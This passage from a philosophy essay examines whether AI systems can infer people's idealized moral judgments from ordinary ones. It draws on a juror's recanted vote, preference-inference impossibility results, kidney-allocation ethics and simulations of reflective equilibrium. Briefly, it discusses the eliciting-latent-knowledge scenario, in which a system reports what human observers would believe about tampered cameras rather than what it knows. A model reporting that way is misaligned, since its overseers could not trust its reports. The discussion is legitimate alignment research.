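A defender of the inference could propose testing longer reflection in stages. Researchers would train a system on judgments that people reach in ten minutes and have it predict what the same people think after ten hours. They would then train it on the ten-hour judgments and have it predict what those people think after a hundred hours. If the errors stayed about the same size, apart from the noise in people's answers, that would be evidence that the system had learned how people respond to reasons. If the errors grew, researchers could use the rate of growth to estimate how far ahead to trust the system. Volunteers might give only a few hundred hours to such a study, so a prediction of what the man would think about eating animals after a century of reflection would still depend on the assumption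 that the pattern continued.

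## What actual deliberation shows about ideal deliberation

Giving people a hundred hours to think would remove haste, but people also reach moral conclusions while outnumbered, badly informed or with something to gain. Ideal reflection is supposed to exclude these conditions. A predictor is scored on how well it forecasts the conclusions people actually reach, so a good one has to reproduce their errors, and it can do so without identifying them as errors.

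### A juror who gave way

In 2008, Johnny Galvan Jr. served on the Texas jury that sentenced Melissa Lucio to death for the murder of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. In *I voted to sentence Melissa Lucio. I was wrong* (2022), Galvan recalled that he had not wanted a death sentence but felt pressured by the other jurors. The Innocence Project, which campaigned for Lucio, reported his account of the votes in *‘I Was Wrong’ Says Juror Who Voted to Sentence Melissa Lucio* (2022). By that account, the jury was evenly split at first, but after the second vote Galvan was the only juror still in favour of a life sentence, and he eventually voted for death.

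The correct forecast of Galvan's last vote was death, and a predictor would have had to allow for the eleven people who disagreed with him to reach it. The sentence he would have chosen alone would have been the wrong forecast. If nine in ten lone holdouts give way, the best forecast is a 90% chance of giving way. That forecast is equally good whether the predictor represents holdouts as persuaded, as worn down, or simply as people who usually change their vote at this point.

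Removing the pressure on Galvan would not have been enough to reveal his idealized verdict, because the jury also lacked evidence. According to the Innocence Project's *Trial Judge Recognizes Melissa Lucio's Innocence*, Lucio's trial judge later found her "actually innocent". New medical evidence persuaded the judge that Mariah died of a head injury from an accidental fall on stairs two days earlier, and that her bruises were a complication of the fall. The finding did not itself overturn the conviction, which only the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals can do. A system that corrected Galvan's vote only for pressure would have reported that he favoured a life sentence for a woman who, on the judge's findings, had not killed anyone.

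*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans 2009) analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors who had decided felony cases in four large urban courts. More than a third said that, as a "one-person jury", they would have given a different verdict from their jury's. Some of these jurors had held out and prevented a verdict, but others had gone along with a decision they privately rejected.

Waters and Hans acknowledge that some jurors may have reported the view they held before deliberating. Those jurors might since have changed their minds for good reasons. Earlier research had found that a jury's first ballot is strongly related to its verdict, so a forecaster who knew the first ballot could predict verdicts well without knowing which jurors had been persuaded by a better argument and which had given up.

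### Separating values from mistakes

A predictor with varied enough data could learn that pressure changed a juror's vote, for example by comparing how he votes by show of hands and by secret ballot. But this would not show that giving way was a mistake, because he might care more about reaching agreement than about the sentence.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behavioural data is enough by itself to determine what a person wants. A person's *policy*, π, specifies what they do in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what they want by assigning a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with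 the person if p(R) = π.

A simplified juror votes for a life sentence if he decides alone or if the jury is evenly split, and for death if the other eleven jurors all want it. The table shows three accounts of him.

| Account | What he values | How he chooses | Alone | Even split | Eleven want death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Life +1, death −1 in every situation | Takes the option he values more, but joins the others if they all disagree with him | Life | Life | Death |
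| Consensus-minded | Life +1, death −1, except that joining a group of eleven is +1 and opposing it is −1 | Always takes the option he values more | Life | Life | Death |
| Perverse | Death +1, life −1 in every situation | Takes the option he values less, but joins the others if they all want the same thing | Life | Life | Death |

All three accounts predict every vote correctly, but they imply different ways to help him when he faces the other eleven jurors. A system acting on his values would support a life sentence if he is weak-willed, and a death sentence under either of the other accounts.

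Suppose researchers now give him a secret ballot, and he votes for life even though the other eleven want death. They have learned that he gives way only when the others can see his vote. But both accounts can be revised to fit this result. He may be weak-willed but affected by pressure only when people are watching, or he may be consensus-minded and also value being seen to agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Longer observation wouldn't help, because they already assume the observer knows the whole policy. They also apply an earlier result about a system that tries to serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which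 its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best it could have done, is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Any compatible pair contains enough information to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. In the third, they want the opposite of everything they do and always fail.

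An account that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally but do not prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of such effects. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner, as in the perverse account of the juror, makes the program only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true account had the shortest code.

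A predictor might also model how a person reaches decisions, which is more informative than the decisions alone. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If we could inspect her decision procedure and found that it calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, that would suggest she wants money. But we would first have to identify which part of her brain represents the chance of winning, and that raises the problem of interpretation again. In ordinary life we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although Armstrong and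 Mindermann note that we already make many assumptions about what people want when we interpret such behaviour.

### Knowing everything that someone would do

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an "easy goal inference problem", in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open even in this form.

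Christiano explains that researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates them, mistakes included. To choose better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Accuracy does not measure whether it has this right, so Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. A simple model of error works well enough for narrow tasks such as driving, because drivers behave roughly rationally, but he doubts that one would work for designing a city or running a company. He expects ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, so he is especially interested in what would still be missing.

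Even when a question has a factual answer, a system may learn to report what people would say instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the predicted pictures may show happy people whatever is really happening, even if the model has information about the tampering. Suppose developers train a second system to answer questions about what is happening, and grade it by whether its answers match those of human observers. It could learn to use the first model's information to report what is happening, or it could learn to report what a person watching the screens would say. Both methods get the same grades as long as the observers are right.

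A system trained in 2008 to match jurors' answers would have answered that Lucio was guilty, even if it had worked out from medical records that Mariah had fallen. In moral questions, what counts as reporting the truth depends on the account of moral correctness. On a substantive account, the system could report a moral fact instead of human opinion. On a procedural account, the truth is what people would say under conditions that the system's graders have never experienced, so a system trained to match the graders would report their present opinion instead.

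### Forecasting the reflection directly

Someone who accepts a procedural account can object that there is no need to separate the juror's values from his mistakes. On that account, the juror's idealized verdict is whatever he would conclude given, say, the medical evidence, a secret ballot and as much time as he wanted. Christiano's table contains that verdict, because it lists what the juror would do after any sequence of observations, including these. A predictor only has to forecast that one response.

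This reply succeeds against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which is about dividing a known policy into values and mistakes. But real predictors don't know the full policy, and a good record of predictions under ordinary conditions gives limited assurance about predictions under ideal conditions.

Even with the table, someone has to choose a procedure to know which entry to read. To design a procedure that is free of pressure, the designer must know which influences count as pressure. Eleven jurors who keep telling the twelfth how badly a child suffered may be bullying him, or they may be giving him a reason. So the designer has to make the same kind of judgment about the procedure that an observer would have to make about the juror's vote.

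The procedural approach still makes the task smaller. A designer can settle a few general matters, such as whether to use secret ballots, and apply them to everyone, whereas someone trying to find every mistake in a person's behaviour would need a model of error for thousands of separate choices. But some proposed improvements concern the person more than the surroundings. Arbital lists greater self-control as one way to extrapolate someone's volition, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. With more self-control, the juror might stand firm against the other eleven, or he might restrain his stubbornness and accept that they could be right.

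### Regret and retraction

People often say which of their past choices were mistakes, and explain that they were tired, that somebody misled them, or, as Galvan did, that they gave in. A predictor of what people say has to predict these remarks too, so it would learn something about mistakes.

What the simplified juror says later might help us choose between the accounts of him. If he says ten years later that he wishes he had held out, that supports the weak-willed account, whereas if he says he is glad the jury reached a decision together, that supports the consensus-minded one.

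Each account can still explain either remark. A juror who tends to follow the consensus might express regret because the people around him now think the sentence was wrong. Galvan's retraction came during a public campaign. The Innocence Project's *Jury Foreperson Supports New Trial for Melissa Lucio* reports that more than 80 members of the Texas House of Representatives had asked for clemency, as had four of the jurors who voted for death. Most of us would still trust what Galvan wrote in 2022 over his vote in 2008, because we assume that people usually judge their choices better when they know more and have had time to think.

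Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a belief about which values are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a system given a few minimal assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

People's corrections to their own choices can reveal a lot, as *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) shows in an experiment on risky choices. Participants were asked whether they wanted their choices to follow six rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. They could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries in ways that could break the rules. When a participant's choices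 conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the rule, the choices, both or neither.

About 85% of participants wanted to follow the rules for choosing between lotteries, and only about 10% wanted to follow rules that stated the opposite, so they were not just agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. But people who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who did not. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

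Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain after understanding it, and nearly half the violations were mistakes in this sense. Knowing that a participant had endorsed a rule did not help predict whether they would break it, but it mattered a great deal for what they thought of their choices afterwards. A system trained to forecast participants' first choices would have had little reason to keep track of these endorsements unless it also had to forecast the revised choices.

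Treating the revised choices as better is a normative assumption. Nielsen and Rehbeck justify it on the grounds that participants had more information by then, but they do not conclude that violations of these rules are always mistakes. In over a third of cases, participants kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, so their responses would give no clear guidance to a system designed to correct them. The rules are also much simpler than moral principles, and far more people accept them.

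People's judgments about their own mistakes also depend on how others ask. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to separate mistakes from intended choices, and that both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants then contradicted their earlier view of what was rational. Other studies show that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Regrets are also an incomplete record of mistakes. Galvan published his, but a juror who says nothing may be either content with the verdict or ashamed of it.

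Philosophers have also written about what conditions would improve moral judgment, and a system trained on their work could learn to predict what they would count as an error. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers' proposals for working out what people really want have all been underspecified and disputed. Ordinary moral argument contains many more accusations of error, but people mostly direct them at their opponents. A predictor could learn from both sources when people call something a bias, but that wouldn't settle whether it is one.

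### Correcting the judgments of a surgeon

The most detailed plan for predicting idealized judgments from ordinary ones concerns kidney transplants. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a surgeon whose hospital woke him at three in the morning. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

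Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose an AI system that would predict what a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. They take these conditions from the *ideal observer* tradition, which connects right and wrong with what such an observer would approve of. They treat the observer's approval as evidence that an act is right, not as what makes it right. They also want the system to help people apply their own standards, because most people already agree that moral judgments should not come from ignorance, confusion or bias.

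The plan starts with a survey that asks members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. The researchers then clarify the answers, remove duplicates and add features that moral philosophers have proposed. New participants check the revised list, which divides the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial. In early results, the vast majority agreed that race, religion and wealth should not count, and almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and how many dependents a patient had.

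Next, participants choose between pairs of patients in cases where the relevant features conflict, much as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. They can also choose to flip a coin, which shows the differences they regard as too small to matter. A machine learning system then fits a model to each person's choices. The model predicts what people would actually decide, including their mistakes, which are corrected later.

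To correct for bias, the researchers would hide the features that people agree should not count. Bias can still enter through related information, such as a postal code that indicates race or wealth. They would therefore also compare the chances of otherwise similar patients, for example black and white patients, and adjust the system for any difference. To correct for confusion, they would vary how many features participants see. If a participant gives a feature a lot of weight when patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the researchers might conclude that the longer list confused the participant.

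To correct for ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their answers change. Suppose 70% of people who receive no information about alcoholism would give a former heavy drinker lower priority, compared with 60% of those who receive some, 55% of those who receive a moderate amount and 52.5% of those who receive a lot. Each drop is half the size of the previous one, so the researchers might extrapolate to 50% for fully informed people.

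In the 1970s, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming his claim and conclude that statistical methods can reveal what the public would believe under better conditions.

Extrapolating to 50% assumes that the pattern continues, which researchers could test by giving people still more information. The result also depends on which facts they choose. Facts about how addiction works might lower support for penalizing drinkers, while facts about how many patients start drinking again might raise it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat a changed judgment as better if the new information is relevant and participants see it as relevant. Researchers can ask participants about the second condition, but they have to judge the first themselves.

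The corrections for bias also require such judgments. A survey can show that people disagree about whether a patient's dependents should count, but not that one side is biased. Even when nearly everyone agrees that wealth should not count, a participant who thinks it should would have this view removed as a bias, because the list of biases comes from the majority. The correction then imposes an outside standard on this person, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hoped to avoid. They also list favouritism towards family and friends as a bias. That seems right for a surgeon allocating kidneys, but many people think it is wrong for a parent not to favour her own children.

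They acknowledge that confusion may be hard to distinguish from a judgment that depends on context. Someone may care about a patient's dependents only when other facts make them important, such as the patient being their sole carer. This is the same problem as the juror's, since on one account the change comes from a mistake and on the other it comes from what the person values. Similarly, they want to correct clear errors in reasoning about probabilities while respecting "legitimate" aversion to risk, but someone has to decide which aversions are legitimate.

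They intend the surgeon to make the final decision. If the system's prediction matches his judgment, he can be more confident, and if it differs, he has a reason to think again or consult a colleague. This use requires much less than a complete model of his idealized values, because he can examine a surprising answer and reject it. He could not do that if the system acted directly on its corrected prediction.

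### What more data could settle

Much of the difficulty in inferring ideal deliberation from ordinary deliberation comes from missing evidence, which researchers could collect. They could ask jurors for a private verdict before and after deliberation, which would remove the ambiguity in Waters and Hans's question. They could also give former jurors evidence that the trial left out, and compare secret ballots with a show of hands. Similar experiments on other moral questions would show how far pressure, tiredness and missing information change people's conclusions, and whether people later approve of the changes. Training a system on such data would encourage it to represent these influences separately.

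The data would not determine which influences to remove. Almost everyone already regards missing evidence and extreme haste as sources of error, so the choice is easy in those cases. The choice is harder for loyalty and emotion, which people often defend as part of what they value.

Suppose the man who gave up pork after visiting a farm did so because the sight of the animals upset him, and a system can reliably forecast that he would have kept eating it if he had only read a calm description of the place. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count excessive emotion as a source of error, so somebody has to decide whether his was excessive. His daughter may think that being upset was how he came to understand what the farm was like, while his brother may think it stopped him from weighing the farmers' side. They could agree on every forecast about him, including that he will never regret his decision,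 and still disagree about which conditions would show what he really values.

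## Whether moral reflection has a single endpoint

Even if the man's daughter and his brother agreed on the conditions for reflection, including whether his distress at the farm should count, there might still be no single answer to predict. Reflection under those conditions could end in several places or never end. The table lists four possibilities.

| How reflection goes | Example | What a predictor could know |
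|---|---|---|
| Everyone reaches the same endpoint | The man and his brother both come to the same view about eating animals | One point |
| Each person has their own endpoint | The man always ends up vegetarian, and his brother always ends up eating meat | One point for each person |
| The endpoint depends on the path | The man ends up vegetarian if he visits the farm before he hears the farmers' side, and otherwise doesn't | Several points for each person, with the paths that lead to them, or a probability for each point |
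| Revision never settles | The man keeps changing his mind however long he reflects | At most, how often he would hold each view |

Moral reflection could also have a single endpoint on some topics but not on others. People might all come to agree that cruelty to pigs is wrong but never agree on whether killing a pig painlessly is wrong.

### Why reflection might bring people together

The philosopher Michael Smith starts from the way people argue about morals. The man and his daughter each think the other is mistaken, and each gives reasons that are meant to count for anybody, unlike people who disagree about whether coffee tastes nice. Smith concludes that a claim about what someone has reason to do is a claim about what all fully rational people would want done in those circumstances. Such people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and have made their desires as coherent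 as they can. If they would not agree, then on Smith's account nobody has reasons of the kind that people argue about. He expects agreement partly because argument has helped to produce it before, on questions such as slavery and the rights of women.

Derek Parfit also expected people to agree under ideal conditions. Smith thought the agreement of rational people makes a claim about reasons true, whereas Parfit thought some things matter whatever anyone thinks. He expected people to recognise most of these truths if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. In one of his examples, a man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational, however consistent his preferences might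 be. He also accepted that deep disagreement under ideal conditions would count against his view.

If either philosopher is right, prediction becomes much easier. A predictor could learn about the man's endpoint by studying how his brother or a stranger reflects, because the differences between them would disappear as they reflected.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that past moral agreement is good evidence that moral reflection has a single endpoint. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they suggest other reasons why liberal values have spread. The countries that held them may have happened to win wars and industrialise first. The values may suit industrial economies, or trade may reward countries for thinking alike. These causes need not operate among people reflecting under ideal conditions.

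Pressure can also produce agreement that later becomes sincere. In the nineteenth century, the US government pressed the Mormon church to end polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A reflection procedure that removed pressure might remove some of this agreement.

Much present agreement is also about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. They start to disagree when basic needs are met and they have to decide which kind of life to aim for. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to widen these disagreements, because it will let people pursue each goal much further.

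### Different starting points

Sharon Street, who rejects Parfit's view, argues that evolution gave people many of their basic moral attitudes, such as the conviction that they should look after their children, because those attitudes helped their ancestors leave descendants. She poses a dilemma for anyone who believes in moral truths that hold whatever people think. If evolution had no connection with these truths, it would have pushed people towards them only by an extraordinary coincidence. If there was a connection, those who believe in such truths have to explain how believing them helped people's ancestors. Street argues that there is a simpler explanation, which is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they should care for them.

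On Street's own view, what people have reason to do follows from the values they already hold, together with the facts. Darwin speculated that if people lived as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street holds that these women would still accept the duty after perfect reflection if the rest of their values supported it. Similarly, the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays would not be making a mistake if his values were coherent.

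This doesn't rule out agreement among humans, who share most of their evolutionary history, but it means that any agreement would come from similar starting points and isn't guaranteed. A predictor would have to find out how much people's starting points differ and whether those differences survive reflection.

Forethought's essay gives a reason to think that some moral disagreements would remain after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "free parameters" in ethics, meaning questions that neither facts nor logic seem to settle if there are no independent moral truths. Two people might both become convinced that only pleasure matters and still have to decide which experiences are best, including ones nobody has yet had. People with other theories have to decide how much one good is worth relative to another, and whether a good counts for less when there is already plenty of it.

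Small chances of disagreement add up. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, and the questions are independent, they have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten (0.9¹⁰). With twenty questions, the chance is 12%. But the answers may not be independent, since one shared attitude could settle many of them. How much complete agreement matters depends on the purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to know whether people would agree on the best possible future, and they think that getting even one such question wrong could lose most of that future's value. People could disagree about the best future and still agree about how to treat pigs.

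### Lives that one mind cannot hold together

Smith and Parfit both rely on people having all the relevant information. For the man, this might include what it is like to be a farmer who has killed animals all his life and feels at ease with it, and what it is like to grow up in a community that has never eaten meat and finds the idea disgusting. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have each argued that nobody could know all of this at once.

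Sobel's argument concerns theories on which a life is good for someone if they would want it after learning what every available life is like. He points out that some lives depend on not knowing what other lives are like, such as the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else the wider society offers. Someone who remembers many other lives cannot have that person's experience. Similarly, the farmer may be at ease partly because he has never felt the disgust.

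Sobel considers ways around this problem. The idealized person could live the lives one after another, but the memory of each would affect how they experienced the next, so the order would matter. Or they could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembered hundreds of lives might be overwhelmed or bored by them, and it is unclear why their choice should then be the right one.

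Rosati adds that people's characters determine what they can appreciate. A timid person and a reckless one could climb the same mountain and have different experiences. To know every life from the inside, somebody would need traits that no single person can combine. If the man somehow became a being with all these traits, he could also reasonably ask why that being's preferences should govern his life.

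A defender of idealized values could weaken the requirement of full information. A person could learn about other lives through conversation and novels, or several versions of the person could each learn about a few lives and then compare what they learned. These proposals are sensible, but they give up the idea that full information picks out one vantage point. Somebody has to decide which lives the person learns about, in what order, and how the different versions settle their disagreements. A prediction of what the person would think when fully informed therefore has to specify these choices.

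### Simulated reflection

Some philosophers have turned the best-known account of moral reflection into computer models, which lets them count how often it reaches the same endpoint. In this account, as *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes it, people start with their views on a subject and try to capture them in a few principles. When the views and principles conflict, people keep adjusting one or the other until they fit together. This final state is called *reflective equilibrium*.

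Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a subject as a fixed list of sentences, with valid arguments connecting some of them. A person has a set of commitments, C, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, T, which is a set of principles taken from the same list. The starting commitments are C₀. The model scores each combination as follows:

Z = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C, C₀)

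*Account* is higher when the theory implies the commitments and nothing else. *Systematicity* is higher when few principles imply many sentences, and *faithfulness* is higher when the person has given up few of their starting commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The simulated person picks the theory that scores best with their present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until nothing changes.

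Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the belief about diverting the trolley. Someone who put more weight on faithfulness to their original views might instead look for a different principle.

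DebateLab@KIT's project page *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* reports that the model's adjustment process always comes to a stop. We would expect this from the design, because each adjustment either raises the score or leaves it the same, and a fixed list of sentences allows only a finite number of combinations. We therefore can't infer from the model whether real reflection settles, since people keep thinking of new sentences.

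Computer simulations can measure how often simulated subjects reach the same position. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) generated 13,000 subjects, each with seven sentences, their negations and a random set of arguments. He ran the process from two random starting positions for each subject, for a total of 26,000 runs. About half of the runs (13,621) reached a full equilibrium, meaning that the score was the highest possible and the theory implied exactly the subject's commitments.

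Of the runs that reached a full equilibrium, 77% could have reached only that one. The other 23% could have reached a different one from the same start, only because the model chose at random when two adjustments scored equally well. Freivogel also looked at the 2,444 pairs of starting positions in which each position led to exactly one equilibrium. In only 27% of these pairs did both positions lead to the same one. The results depended on the weights, as the table shows.

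| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Runs with only one equilibrium | Pairs that shared an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% |

Simulated people agreed more often when they cared more about simple, powerful principles and less about their original views. Each way of weighting these concerns is in effect a different reflection procedure, so even the amount of agreement depends on the procedure chosen.

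The process brought people closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In another test, Freivogel took 30 topics and started the process from each of the 2,186 possible positions on each topic. For a typical topic, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views, but not every view.

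A predictor who knew the subject and the weights but nothing about the person could therefore rule out most combinations of views. It could not be sure of the person's final view on any one sentence, because in all 30 subjects every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and its negation in another. That result includes very strange starting positions, and real people probably resemble each other more. But Freivogel expects larger subjects to produce more ties and so more equilibria. His simulated people also never talk to each other, and talking might bring their views together or drive them apart.

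### Parting ways from the same start

In a second kind of model, people meet cases one at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe each case by a string of yes-or-no features. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

Suppose two people judge whether eating meat is acceptable by four features: the animal lived well, it died painlessly, the eater needs the food, and the species is common. Both start with the principle that eating meat is acceptable when at least three of the four are true. In this notation, the centre is YYYY and the tolerance is one feature. Both then meet a case in which the animal lived well and was of a common species, but it died painfully and the eater did not need the food (YNNY). Both feel that eating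 it is acceptable, although their principle forbids it.

In the model, they can ignore the feeling, put the case off, raise the tolerance or move the centre. Suppose both move the centre as little as possible. Moving it to either YNYY or YYNY would bring the new case under the principle, so one person may choose YNYY and the other YYNY. The next case is an animal that lived badly and died painfully, but somebody needed the food (NNYY). This differs from YNYY in one feature and from YYNY in three, so the first person accepts it and the second rejects it. The model doesn't let anyone reconsider a case they have already classified, so the two can no longer reach the same equilibrium.

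Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a group to reach the same one. They tried giving everyone the same starting principle, the same intuitions, the same order of cases or the same way of handling conflicts. Simulated people could still diverge even when they had several of these in common. Agreement became more likely when the shared intuitions also clustered around a common feature, but was not guaranteed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence one another.

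The rule against reconsidering cases weakens this evidence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter included it to make equilibrium easier for individuals to reach, but it also makes the effects of early accidents permanent. In real reflection, the two people could return to the hungry person's meal after a hundred more cases, and they might no longer differ. The result is more informative about people who must settle questions as they go, as judges do when they follow precedent.

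Modellers have not settled on one version of the process either. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four variants of the first model over many weights and starting positions. They could not say in general which performed best, and concluded that the choice depends on the model's purpose.

### Order effects among philosophers

Experiments show that the order of scenarios can influence even people with the most practice at moral reflection. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, varying which scenario came first. Some pairs compared harming someone as a means, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, with harming him as a side effect, such as diverting the trolley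 towards him. Others compared acting with failing to act, or people who did the same thing with different luck.

The order of the cases affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In models like those above, people use principles to correct their judgments about cases. If the order of the cases helps determine the principle, these corrections can spread the arbitrary effect of order to other judgments.

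Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection would reduce these effects. In experiments published in 2015, they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or were experts on it, were influenced as much as the others.

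Suppose philosophers are randomly assigned to hear the same cases in one of two orders, and 60% endorse a principle after one order but 45% after the other. Then at least 15% of them must have an answer that depends on the order. A predictor that knew the order could forecast the group's answers well. But for each philosopher whose answer depends on the order, it would have two candidates for what they really think about the principle, and no reason to prefer either.

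A short delay in an online experiment is far from ideal reflection. Someone who had heard the cases in both orders and knew about the order effect might reach a view that no longer depended on which came first. The experiments show that expertise and a little extra thought don't remove path dependence, but they don't show whether centuries of thought would.

### Reflection that never settles

Reflection might also have no natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines being told that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with other copies checking every step. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. Any process he describes might contain mistakes that a longer one would catch, so choosing one begins to feel like a competition to name the largest number. He allows that the answers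 might stop changing at some point, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they will.

Whether a predictor would have anything to know in this case depends on how people's views change as they reflect. Forethought's essay compares people reflecting to people walking from the same spot. They are still close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the similarity of people's views today is weak evidence about where long reflection would take them.

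The analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back towards each other. Suppose a view can be represented by a point on a line, and each year of reflection moves a person by a random amount, typically one unit. Two people who start together will typically be √(2n) units apart after n years. Now suppose each year also moves everyone 1% of the way towards a common centre, perhaps because some considerations influence everyone. The table shows the typical distance between the two people.

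| Years of reflection | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 4.5 | 14 | 141 |
| 1% pull towards a common centre | 4.3 | 9.3 | 10 |

With the pull, both people never stop changing their minds, but a predictor could still know how often each would hold any given view. Without the pull, the predictor's uncertainty would grow without limit. The two cases look almost the same for the first ten years, so we might not be able to tell which one applies even after a decade-long experiment in which volunteers did nothing but reflect.

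### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith examines three ways in which someone might justify choosing one reflection procedure over another, and finds problems with each.

The choice could rest on something that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, and full information is the best candidate. It would correct factual mistakes like Fred's about the diamond, but facts alone don't tell people how to resolve conflicts among the things they want. A being with full information would also be very unlike the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines doing something it can't explain to him. He could create that world or a world of happy puppies, and he doesn't know whether this other version of himself has seen something precious or gone wrong.

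Another way to choose a procedure is to use the one the person now prefers. But people may have conflicting preferences about procedures. Some would choose one that shut out information early and left them permanently deceived. And if their present preference determines which procedure is right, they could never discover that they had chosen the wrong one.

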